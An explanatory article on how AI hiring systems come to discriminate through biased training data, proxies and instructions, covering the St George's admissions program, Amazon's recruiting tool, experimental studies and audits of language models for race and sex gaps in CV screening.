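# Discrimination from Training Data and Instructions in AI Hiring Systems, and How Audits Find It

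## How AI hiring systems decide, and what counts as discrimination

AI hiring systems are software that screens, scores or ranks job applicants. Employers usually buy them from software vendors because applications arrive faster than staff can read them. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the research, reports an average of more than 100 candidates per job posting and cites a count of over 250 AI tools sold to human resources (HR) departments. A system can discriminate because the data it learned from reflects past prejudice, or because the people who set it up gave it rules or instructions that disadvantage some group. A rejected applicant cannot tell which of these caused the rejection, and both may have contributed.

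Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring depend heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as use. SHRM, the American professional association for HR staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. HR had adopted AI in 39% of respondents' organisations, and 27% of organisations used it for recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers receive many applications, so the share of applicants who encounter AI is probably higher than the share of employers that use it. These figures are rough, because SHRM did not weight the answers to represent employers at large, and it gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Not all of the 27% use AI to judge applicants, since recruiting uses also include scheduling interviews and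 placing advertisements.

Vendors report much higher numbers. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that nearly 80% of hiring managers use AI, based on a survey by Resume Genius, which sells a CV builder. But a manager can use AI without the employer having adopted a hiring system. Only 19% in the same survey said that AI screens out some candidates under rules people have set.

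### From the advertisement to the decision

Suppose a woman and 399 other people apply to an insurance company for a job as a claims handler. Software may have affected whether she saw the advertisement. The employer instructs an advertising platform whom to reach. The platform's delivery system, trained on how people responded to earlier advertisements, then picks who sees this one. Anyone it doesn't pick will be missing from every later count of applicants.

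When she uploads her CV, a parser sorts its contents into fields for employers, job titles, dates, degrees and skills. Many parsers are themselves trained on examples, and they can put a foreign qualification or details from an unusual layout in the wrong field, or leave them out. She also fills in a questionnaire. Some of its questions are filters, such as whether she holds a driving licence. These filters follow fixed instructions and involve no learning, and an applicant who gives the wrong answer is rejected however good the CV is.

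The system then compares the remaining applicants with the job. Fabris and colleagues describe products that combine machine learning with Boolean matching (checking whether a keyword is present) and simple sorting by skill, location or industry. Some employers add a computer game or a recorded video interview, which a model scores. In some products, that score depends on how closely the applicant resembles current staff. The system then gives each applicant a score or a rank. Training data matter most at this step, because a model trained on past hires bases its standard of a good applicant on them.

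The insurer wants to interview 60 people, so the cut-off falls between the 60th and 61st applicants. This cut-off is another instruction. Because of it, one applicant can get an interview and another a rejection over a difference of half a point, which may mean very little.

A recruiter makes the final decision and can in principle overrule the ranking. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its main finding, that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions in which no person plays a meaningful part. Most of the employers, however, regarded their tools as decision support, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment*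 (2026). The evidence is thin, because the employers took part voluntarily and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* states that it is not an audit. Even so, a tool meant to support decisions can end up making them. If the insurer's recruiter reads only the top 60 of the 400 applications, however carefully, the software has rejected the other 340 on its own.

Employers make other decisions about workers in much the same way. Fabris and colleagues list tools that allocate work, suggest promotions and estimate who is likely to leave, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 98% of 300 HR leaders at US companies expected software to help with that year's layoffs. These decisions feed back into hiring because dismissing a worker early creates a record of short tenure, and tenure is one of the outcomes that hiring models learn to predict.

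Older hiring systems score applicants by predicting one outcome. A vendor collects past applications, labels each one "hired" or "rated highly", for example, and trains a model to estimate that label from the rest of the application. The employer then adds filters and a cut-off. Newer systems may use a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of general text, then shapes how it answers in a later stage called post-training. The model may not have been trained on any of the employer's records. The employer or vendor directs it with a prompt, a text that accompanies each CV and may contain the job description, the criteria, a scale from 1 to 10 and a remark about the sort of person who fits the team.

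This difference affects where to look for the source of a disparity. To change the standard a predictive model applies, a vendor generally has to retrain it on records that the vendor or the employer holds and could examine. An employer can change the standard a language model applies in an afternoon by rewriting a sentence in its instructions, but the model's training text belongs to its developer, is vast, and mostly has nothing to do with hiring. Many products combine the two designs, for instance by using a language model to summarise the CV and a predictive model to score the summary.

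### Protected characteristics, proxies and ratios

Discrimination law forbids employers to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. Hiring software seldom needs the characteristic itself to discriminate, because other information, such as a college or a hobby, may partly reveal it. Permitted information that does this is called a proxy. Fabris and colleagues give the examples of voice in a video interview, which can stand in for gender, and names and spoken languages on a CV, which can stand in for a migration background. Some proxies also contain information that an employer has reason to want. A short commute may make a worker more contented, for example, but past discrimination has shaped where people live, so a system that favours short commutes may also sort applicants by race.

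Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment*, called direct discrimination in Europe and the UK, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. An example would be the insurer's system giving the claims handler a lower score than it would give the same CV under a man's name. *Disparate impact*, an American term, means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another, without enough justification in the needs of the job. The European and British concept of indirect discrimination is similar. For example, a filter that rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than a year would probably exclude more women than men, even though it does not mention sex. Whether the employer may keep the filter depends largely on whether the job requires an unbroken record. Training data that reflects prejudice can lead to both kinds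 of discrimination, and so can a badly chosen instruction.

Disparities are at least easy to measure. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the system recommends or advances. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group. Say that 250 of the insurer's 400 applicants were men and 150 were women, and that 45 men and 15 women finished above the cut-off. Then

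impact ratio for women = (15 ÷ 150) ÷ (45 ÷ 250) = 0.10 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.56.

Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, any ratio below 0.8 deserves scrutiny. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued in 1978 to set standards for how employers choose staff (*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2019).

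A ratio of 0.56 is evidence of discrimination but does not prove it. More of the men may have handled claims before, or the gap may be due to chance, which significance tests help gauge. Psychologists who design employment tests have long made this point. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* describes professional principles that encourage practitioners to look for predictive bias, meaning scores that systematically misjudge how one group will perform, but reject the view that fairness requires equal outcomes. However, the measure of performance can itself be biased. Fabris and colleagues review evidence that stereotypes can lower supervisors' ratings of women and of Black employees. A test that accurately predicts such ratings will pass a check for predictive bias while reproducing the prejudice in them.

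Equal selection rates also don't prove that a system treats men and women equally. A system could take points off every woman and still advance women at the same rate as men if the women who applied were better qualified.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's, a London medical school, learned this in the 1980s. Its admissions program did the same job as a modern CV screener, but for students instead of employees, and it is one of the earliest documented cases of a computer discriminating in selection.

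*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that the school had about 2,000 applicants a year. It interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed, so the first sift of the paper forms largely determined who got an offer. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor himself, wanted to save labour and make the sift more consistent. He studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms, wrote a program to imitate them, and adjusted it until, in 1979, its grades had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

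The administrators found that correlation persuasive, but it measured only how closely the program matched the panel. If the panel marked women down, a program that did the same would correlate with it more closely than one that did not.

The national application form contained no question about race, so the program's data used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and lost three on average for being a woman, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. The case shows both causes of discrimination. The weights came from past decisions, which served the same purpose as labelled training data today, although Franglen fitted the weights by hand. Once he had written them into the program, they were also instructions, fixed rules that anyone with access to the code could have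 read. Some staff did read them, and when an internal review questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that they derived from earlier admissions data and would have only a marginal effect.

In 1984 a junior administrator, William Evans, warned his manager that the program discriminated, and the manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Joe Collier, the senior lecturer who eventually exposed the program, gives a first-hand account in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020). He had noticed a handwritten number on applicants' forms at interviews and had written to the dean four times to ask about the selection process, without getting a proper answer. In November 1986 he happened to pass Evans's open door while Evans was entering applications, and saw fields for sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to make the applicant male and Caucasian,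 and the score was 19, good enough for an interview. With the same applicant entered as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37, which meant rejection.

In Collier's account, a high score was bad, whereas IEEE Spectrum describes points being taken off. The sizes agree, because 37 minus 19 is 18, the sum of the two penalties. Collier had improvised a paired test, in which an auditor changes only the signals of identity in an application and compares the decisions. Because he changed sex and ethnicity together, he could not separate their effects from this one comparison, but Evans told him that ethnicity counted for much more.

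Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination and published its report on 25 February 1988. Within days, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or origin, while Younge's *Figure it out* (1995) gives the figure as up to 60 non-Caucasian applicants in one year. The Commission could have served a formal non-discrimination notice but chose not to. St George's scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had rejected.

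The school maintained that it had not known about the racial element in the program. Evans's warning makes that hard to accept for the institution as a whole, but the Commission found that many staff did not know what the program contained, and it criticised those who knew and failed to report it. Staff who did not know had little reason to suspect a problem, since 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains the higher share by pointing to clearing, the late round in which universities fill their remaining places once exam results are out. Clearing brought in 37% of the non-Caucasian entrants, compared with 11% of the Caucasian entrants, so applicants whom the program had marked down were getting in afterwards on their grades.

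Counting students could not have revealed the program's discrimination, because nobody knew how many people from ethnic minorities had applied, so their selection rate could not be calculated. The Commission therefore recommended that the national application form ask for applicants' racial origin. It also recommended that no one person have sole responsibility for any stage of selection. The admissions bodies for universities and polytechnics began monitoring home applicants by race in 1990.

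## How past decisions in training data become biased scores

At St George's, Geoffrey Franglen worked out himself which details of an application form his colleagues rewarded. In a modern predictive system, a training procedure called supervised learning adjusts the weight on every detail until the model's predictions come as close as possible to the labels on past applications. The labels are its only standard of correctness, so if managers rejected good applicants out of prejudice, training treats each of those rejections as correct.

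*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) explains how this can produce discrimination that nobody intended, and why American employment law is difficult to apply to it. A year earlier, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) presented the same ideas more plainly to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Four of the faults they describe are directly relevant to hiring scores: labels that record prejudice, groups that are missing from the sample, features that measure one group less well, and proxies. A feature is any piece of information the model uses to make its prediction.

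### Four faults in training data

A label usually records somebody's judgement of an applicant or employee. Barocas and Selbst imagine an employer that has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model that learns from those decisions may give applicants with those degrees lower scores. Training on biased performance ratings has the same effect. Even accurate ratings can carry the effects of a hostile workplace into the training data, because people may do worse work there than they would elsewhere.

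Even when the labels are fair, the data may include too few people from some groups. An employer that has hired few older people, for example, has few examples of older people doing well. If its best older employees have different backgrounds from its best younger ones, training will give most of the weight to the younger employees' backgrounds, because most of the successful employees in the data are younger.

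Some employers deliberately narrow the training sample. For *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, Sheard (2025) interviewed 23 people in Australia, 18 of them recruiters, about how they used AI hiring systems. One interviewee had put "our 50 top-performing graduates" through a system to tune it. Another described testing the best staff in a call centre, building a profile of the ideal person from the results, and interviewing only the applicants who matched. The vendor pymetrics also trained its assessments on employers' current staff. Fifty people is a small sample, and a sample of successful employees leaves out everyone the employer overlooked.

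A vendor's training data can be larger and still not match the applicants being scored. Sheard notes that HireVue, which sells video interviews, had experts rate 30,000 interviews to train its scoring, but only 6% of the applicants in that data came from Australia and New Zealand. Sheard recruited interviewees for the study partly through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common any of these practices are.

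Features can also describe one group less accurately than another. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may reveal little about skill at the job. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities at lower rates, so judging applicants by university overlooks more of these groups' able members. A work sample or a longer test might identify them, but employers get the name of the university for free. Sheard also cites a 2020 audit of HireVue, which found that applicants from ethnic minorities gave a disproportionate number of the video interview answers that were too short for the system to score meaningfully.

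Better data would make a model with prejudiced labels, a thin sample or coarse features more accurate, but a model that relies on a proxy such as commuting distance may already be accurate. Evolv, a company that estimated which workers would soon leave their jobs, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Evolv knew that this distance was also linked to race and left it out of its model. Barocas and Selbst say that other companies used it, and see no obvious way to decide how closely a useful feature can correlate with race before an employer should stop using it.

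The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination more narrowly than the word "proxy" might suggest. Under their definition, a neutral-looking practice counts only if it is useful to the employer at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group. The employer need not intend the disadvantage and may know only that the practice gives good results.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how a prejudiced label and a proxy combine. Suppose 500 men and 500 women applied to an employer, and 200 of each were qualified. Managers hired 80% of the qualified men, 50% of the qualified women and nobody else. Of the qualified women, 80 listed a women's college on their CVs, and no qualified man did. The managers paid no attention to the college and hired half of these 80 women and half of the other 120.

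A vendor trains a model on these decisions and, as a precaution, deletes the column for sex. The model still has information about who is qualified and who lists the college. Managers hired 40 of the 80 qualified applicants with the college, so the model estimates their chance of a job at 0.50. The qualified applicants without it are 200 men, of whom managers hired 160, and 120 women, of whom they hired 60. Their estimated chance is

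(160 + 60) ÷ (200 + 120) = 220 ÷ 320 ≈ 0.69.

The employer sets the cut-off at 0.6, with this result:

| Group | Applicants | Hired by managers | Model's score | Selected by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 200 | 160 | 0.69 | 200 |
| Qualified women without the college | 120 | 60 | 0.69 | 120 |
| Qualified women with the college | 80 | 40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unqualified men and women | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

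The model selects 200 of the 500 men (40%) and 120 of the 500 women (24%). The impact ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.60, well under four-fifths (0.80). The college lowers the score because it identifies an applicant as a woman, and the managers hired fewer of the qualified women. The college is irrelevant to the work, and the managers never counted it against anyone.

If the employer simply selected every qualified applicant, it would take 40% of each sex, for an impact ratio of 1.0. Vendors commonly check a model by counting how often it agrees with past decisions, and here that check gives no reason to prefer the fairer rule:

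- The model agrees with the managers on 220 hires, on 40 rejections among the women with the college, and on the 600 unqualified applicants, which makes 860 out of 1,000.
- Selecting everyone qualified agrees with them on 260 hires and on the 600 unqualified applicants, which also makes 860 out of 1,000.

Both rules therefore match the managers' past decisions in 86% of cases. They differ only over the 80 women with the college. The managers hired half of those women, so accepting all 80 and rejecting all 80 each match 40 of their decisions. Even a rule that selected no women could pass this check. If the vendor had kept the column for sex, qualified men would have scored 0.80 and qualified women 0.50. The same cut-off would then have selected every qualified man and no women, again with 86% accuracy.

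A finer check, comparing the scores themselves with the managers' decisions, would favour the biased model. Its scores of 0.50 and 0.69 match those decisions more closely than a single score of 0.65 for everyone qualified. Real data will seldom produce an exact tie, but the problem does not depend on one. As Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC, when a model's inputs are biased, there is no unbiased data to compare it with, and standard tests of validity "will report good performance".

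Comparing the selection rates of men and women would reveal the difference, provided the vendor had recorded applicants' sex outside the model. The example is also easier than most real cases because the CVs plainly show who is qualified. Usually the employer wants the model to determine that, and the managers' decisions may be the only evidence available.

### Missing outcomes and feedback loops

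Employers don't find out how well the applicants they rejected would have done. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a large American company that rejects 95% of applicants on their CVs alone, so it sees how only one applicant in 20 does in an interview. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It affects job performance data even more, since only the people who were hired have any.

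A vendor can deal with the missing outcomes by leaving rejected applicants out of the training data, but the model then learns only from people whom recruiters liked enough to interview. Alternatively, the vendor can label everyone without a job offer as unsuccessful, as a company did in a field experiment reported in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020). The company's data gave the same label to people who had failed an interview and people who had never had one.

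Once an employer uses the system, the system's choices become part of its next training data. Suppose that in the following year another 1,000 people apply to the invented employer, with the same mix as before. The employer hires all 320 whom the model selects, and the vendor retrains the model on both years together, labelling everyone else "not hired". The new estimates for qualified applicants are

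with the college: (40 + 0) ÷ (80 + 80) = 0.25

without the college: (220 + 320) ÷ (320 + 320) ≈ 0.84.

The gap between the scores has grown from 0.19 to 0.59, although the second group of women was as well qualified as the first. A cut-off of 0.45 would have let the women from the college through before retraining but would reject them afterwards, only because the model had rejected women like them the year before. If the vendor instead left rejected applicants out of the retraining data, the score for the college would stay at 0.50 however good these women were, because the employer would never see any of them at work.

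### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is the best-known case of a hiring model that marked women down. Most accounts of it come from a single Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project. According to them, a team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models covered some 50,000 terms and learned from CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. The tool gave candidates between one and five stars.

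By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was treating men and women differently for software jobs and other technical posts. It penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but the sources said the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort people. The legal scholar Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, makes the same objection to withholding protected characteristics from a model.

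Later accounts often say or imply that Amazon launched the tool and that women missed out on jobs because of it. Carter (2024), in *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates*, writes that female candidates "suffered" and that Amazon abandoned the model a year after launch. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* also describes Amazon as having used it. Dastin does not report that the tool was launched or that any applicant missed out on a job because of it. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Some women may have missed out on jobs because of the tool, but the published evidence cannot show whether any did.

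Bias was only part of the reason Amazon ended the project. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope in the project. The tool often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources described its results as almost random. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) lists the shortage of useful candidates as one reason the project ended.

Another common addition to the Reuters report is that the models learned from the CVs of people Amazon had hired, as ITPro's *Amazon's HR proves artificial intelligence is truly dumb* says. Reuters said only that people had submitted the CVs. The difference affects how we explain the bias. If the models learned from Amazon's choices among applicants, those choices may have been prejudiced, and Sheard treats the case as one in which past hiring discrimination shaped the data. But if the models learned what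 a typical CV looked like, the shortage of women among the applicants could have been enough to bias the scores. Reuters did not report what outcome the models predicted, so the case is good evidence of proxies and weaker evidence of prejudiced labels.

### When learned scores are less biased than people

A biased model may still be better than the people it replaces. In the worked example, the managers hired 32% of the men and 20% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.625, which is only slightly better than the model's 0.60. The model also selects all 120 of the qualified women without the college, while the managers hired 60 of them.

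Human decisions are also hard to examine. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, observe that the ambiguity of human decisions often makes it extraordinarily difficult for the legal system to determine whether anyone has discriminated. At St George's, Collier could check what score the same applicant would get with a different sex and ethnicity, but a human assessor who had already read the form could not have judged it afresh.

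Cowgill explains how a model can learn from prejudiced people and end up less prejudiced than they are. The explanation depends on those people being inconsistent. Suppose that recruiters repeatedly choose one of two candidates to interview. The stronger candidate, who would pass 60% of interviews, belongs to a group the recruiters dislike. The weaker candidate would pass 30%. Because of mood, haste or differences between one recruiter and another, the recruiters sometimes choose the stronger candidate anyway, in a proportion *q* of cases. If the model learns from job offers and counts everyone without an interview as a failure, its estimates will approach

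stronger candidate: *q* × 0.6

weaker candidate: (1 − *q*) × 0.3.

The model then always selects the candidate with the higher estimate. If *q* is 0.4, the estimates are 0.24 for the stronger candidate and 0.18 for the other, so the model always selects the stronger candidate, whom the recruiters chose only 40% of the time. If *q* is 0.2, the estimates are 0.12 and 0.24, so the model never selects the stronger candidate, whom the recruiters chose 20% of the time. The model's choice switches at *q* = 1/3. Below that point, automation makes the discrimination worse because it removes the cases in which recruiters still chose the stronger candidate. This happened in the worked example, where the managers hired 40 of the women with the college and the model hired none.

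The theory also requires the inconsistency to be random and the outcome to be reasonably fair. If interviewers failed more than half of the stronger candidates who should have passed, the model would prefer the weaker candidate even if recruiters had chosen whom to interview by tossing a coin. Cowgill expects learned models to reduce bias in many settings but rarely to eliminate it, because that would generally require training data from people who selected candidates at random.

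Cowgill tested the theory at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications. The model estimated at least a 10% chance of a job offer for roughly 800 of about 40,000 new applicants. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the other half went through the usual human screening. Neither interviewers nor candidates knew about the experiment. Candidates whom the model approved but human screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates whom both approved. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and were more productive once in the job.

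The gains came mainly from people whom recruiters had usually turned down but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. Cowgill lists women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges among the groups the company hired more often. However, the March 2020 draft still has placeholders where some of the comparison figures belong. The model could also only add interviews, so the experiment provides little evidence about the people a model would reject if it made all the decisions.

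Some support comes from outside hiring. Cowgill cites a 2017 study by Kleinberg and co-authors that evaluated an algorithm using the random assignment of cases to judges and found promising results for reducing demographic bias.

Li and colleagues found that the benefit to minorities depends on how the model chooses applicants. Their data, from the company that rejects 95% of applicants on their CVs, covered 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science between 2016 and 2019. They simulated two models. The first used supervised learning and chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second added a bonus for uncertainty, so between two applicants with the same predicted chance, it preferred the one whose prediction was less certain. This approach, which the researchers call exploration, gives unfamiliar kinds of applicants interviews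 partly to learn how they do, and adds the results to the training data for the next round.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploration | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Both models chose applicants whom the company was much more likely to hire, and both raised the share of women. But the supervised model cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, while the exploration model more than doubled it. The exploration model still raised that share above the recruiters' level when the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from it. In Cowgill's study, by contrast, a model of the same general kind as the supervised one helped minority candidates. The results may differ because this company's recruiters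 were too consistent in whom they rejected, but neither study tests that explanation.

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because many of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated those applicants' results from the results of similar applicants who were. This works only if recruiters could not identify good applicants from information missing from the data. The assumption is plausible, since recruiters saw little beyond the CV information and never met the applicants. The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and applicants selected by strict recruiters did no better afterwards than those selected by lenient ones. If recruiters had been recognizing strengths that weren't in the data, the strict recruiters' selections should have done better.

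A more basic limit is that the study counts applicants as good if the company would hire them and they would accept. Any prejudice among the interviewers would therefore remain in the labels, and exploration would reproduce it. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small number of employees. Those records suggested that applicants the models favored did no worse on the job than those the recruiters favored, but the evidence is noisy. Employers may also be unable to buy such a system. Li and colleagues believe that most commercial hiring models use supervised learning, and they found no report of a firm using exploration to hire.

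## What language models absorb about applicants from their training

The standard a language model applies to a CV comes from the employer's prompt and from two stages of training, pretraining and post-training. The model usually has no labels from past applicants to set that standard.

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to better predict each next word in its training text, much of which comes from the web. Nobody marks any of the text as fair or unfair. If men's names appear near "engineer" more often than women's names do, learning that pattern improves the model's predictions, so training strengthens the pattern. The result is a base model, which can only continue a text. Given a job description, a CV and the words "Invite to interview:", it adds the word that would probably come next in such a document.

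Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and good answers to them. Human raters or another model then compare answers to the same question, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. These judgments are labels too, and they can carry prejudice just as managers' hiring decisions can. But if raters mark down answers that seem unfair to women or ethnic minorities, the model may learn to favour those groups instead of ignoring sex and race. Post-training can also change a bias even when no example mentions identity. A model trained to weigh a CV closely against a job description may respond more strongly to everything on the CV, including a graduation date that reveals the applicant's age.

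### Race and sex across model generations

Studies from 2024 often found in language models the same prejudices already documented among human recruiters. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which convert texts into numbers so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) had models write over two million emails telling applicants whether they had succeeded. The emails tended to favour White applicants, and applicants with Hispanic names did worst.

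Later results look different. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave the same test to fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The test used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, with four pairs of applicant profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and say "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview.

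Only pairs with two different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, accepted only the White-coded name in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded name in 443, so the gap was

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names.

Gao and colleagues compare this with a gap of 1.6 points in a field experiment on large American employers. No later model significantly favoured White-coded names, and most favoured Black-coded ones. A second test, with 48,048 pairs of men's and women's names per model, gave a similar result for sex. Positive figures in the table mean that the model favoured White or male names, and negative figures mean that it favoured Black or female names. An asterisk marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

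| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | −0.37* | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
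| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | −0.40* | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, apparently by mistake. The race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the sex gap for Gemma are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

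Most of these gaps are small. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of profiles in the race test, so its impact ratio for Black-coded names was about 0.98, well above the four-fifths threshold. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted only about a quarter of profiles. Its gap of 5.80 points means it accepted roughly 22% of the men and 28% of the women, an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the threshold.

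A model can also have a gap near zero and still treat the two names differently in many pairs. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total, but the differences nearly cancelled out, with 1,382 favouring the White-coded name and 1,421 the Black-coded one. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but the name may still have decided the outcome for many applicants without putting either group at an overall disadvantage.

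GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the study from before 2024, so any comparison between generations depends heavily on it, and other tests of GPT-3.5 have produced different results. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score CVs from 0 to 100 and found that it scored women higher than men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two studies of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither. The evidence that newer models rarely favour White or male names in this kind of test is therefore stronger than the evidence that older models generally did.

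Other recent studies also find an advantage for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, concludes from earlier research that higher scores for women are widespread among current models. But *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that the effects of race and sex differed between models. *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), an audit that used Indian names, found no overall difference in scores, though it found some gaps for particular combinations of model and job. The newest model in the test by Gao and colleagues dates from April 2026, and several of the others are their developers' smaller, cheaper versions, so their results may not carry over to larger or newer models.

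### Combinations of race and sex

Testing race and sex separately can miss a bias against one combination of them. An and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned qualifications and names. With other characteristics held equal, Black women scored 0.379 points higher than White men, White women scored 0.223 points higher than White men, and Black men scored 0.303 points lower.

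Averaged over both sexes, Black applicants scored only 0.074 points below White applicants. Black women were 0.156 points ahead of White women, which cancelled about half of the deficit among Black men:

(0.156 − 0.303) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.074.

An audit that compared only Black and White applicants would have found almost no difference. Even a fraction of a point in score matters when many applicants are close to the cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with similar White men, the chance of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 percentage points higher for White women and 1.4 percentage points lower for Black men.

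The researchers later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) reports that all five models, including the one tested first, scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than White men.

A larger and more recent test did not find this pattern. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the effects of race and sex added up, so Black men had an advantage over White men and Black women had a larger one. The models were newer, but they also chose between two applicants instead of scoring one, so the different result may not be due to the models.

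### What post-training changes

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training reversed the race gap, which is plausible. Human recruiters have long favoured White applicants, so a model that only absorbed the patterns in human text would probably favour them too, and something must have pushed the newer models the other way. The reversal also appears in models from several companies, all of which post-train their models to avoid prejudiced answers.

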